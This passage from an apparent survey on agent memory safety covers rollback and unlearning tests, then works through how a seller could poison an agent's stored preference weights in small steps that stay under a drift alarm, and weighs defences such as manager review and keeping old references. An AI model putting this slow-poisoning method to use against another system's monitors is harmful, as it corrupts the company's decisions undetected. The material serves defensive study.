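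By November 2026, the revised survey described several newer methods and tests. ChronoMem restores an agent's whole memory to an earlier version but doesn't undo effects outside it. Another system traces which actions depended on a faulty memory and redoes only those. It improved immediate recovery and lowered cost, though some faults returned later. AfterDeleteBench compares an agent that saw and then deleted some information with one that never saw it, which is a stronger test than searching for the deleted entry.

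### When the reference has to change

The company has to update the reference when its preferences change for legitimate reasons. According to Lam and colleagues, distinguishing drift from a genuine update is an open problem.

Every update to the reference gives a patient attacker a new starting point. Suppose the software raises an alarm at a distance of 0.05 from the reference and saves a new reference every quarter unless the alarm has gone off. A seller who lowers the weight by 0.045 each quarter brings it below 0.5 in seven quarters without setting off that alarm. Monthly updates would follow the company's real preferences more closely, but would let the seller finish in seven months. The reference then works like the acceptance radius from the first example, with larger, less frequent steps. If the cumulative-sum test restarts with each new reference, it also loses the evidence it has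 collected.

If the manager must approve each new reference, the reference no longer updates automatically, but the protection then depends on how well the manager reviews the total change. Kloft and Laskov propose a halt when false alarms rise. This also depends on human judgment, because the system must then load an earlier state that someone considers safe.

Keeping old references helps a company detect manipulation and recover from it. If the seller lowers the weight by 0.02 a quarter, last quarter's copy looks almost identical to the current memory, while the copy from two years ago shows a drop of 0.16. The company can also restore the older copy if it later finds that several approved references were already contaminated. But a company that has slowly come to care more about quality would see the same drop, and restoring the old copy would undo two years of correct learning.
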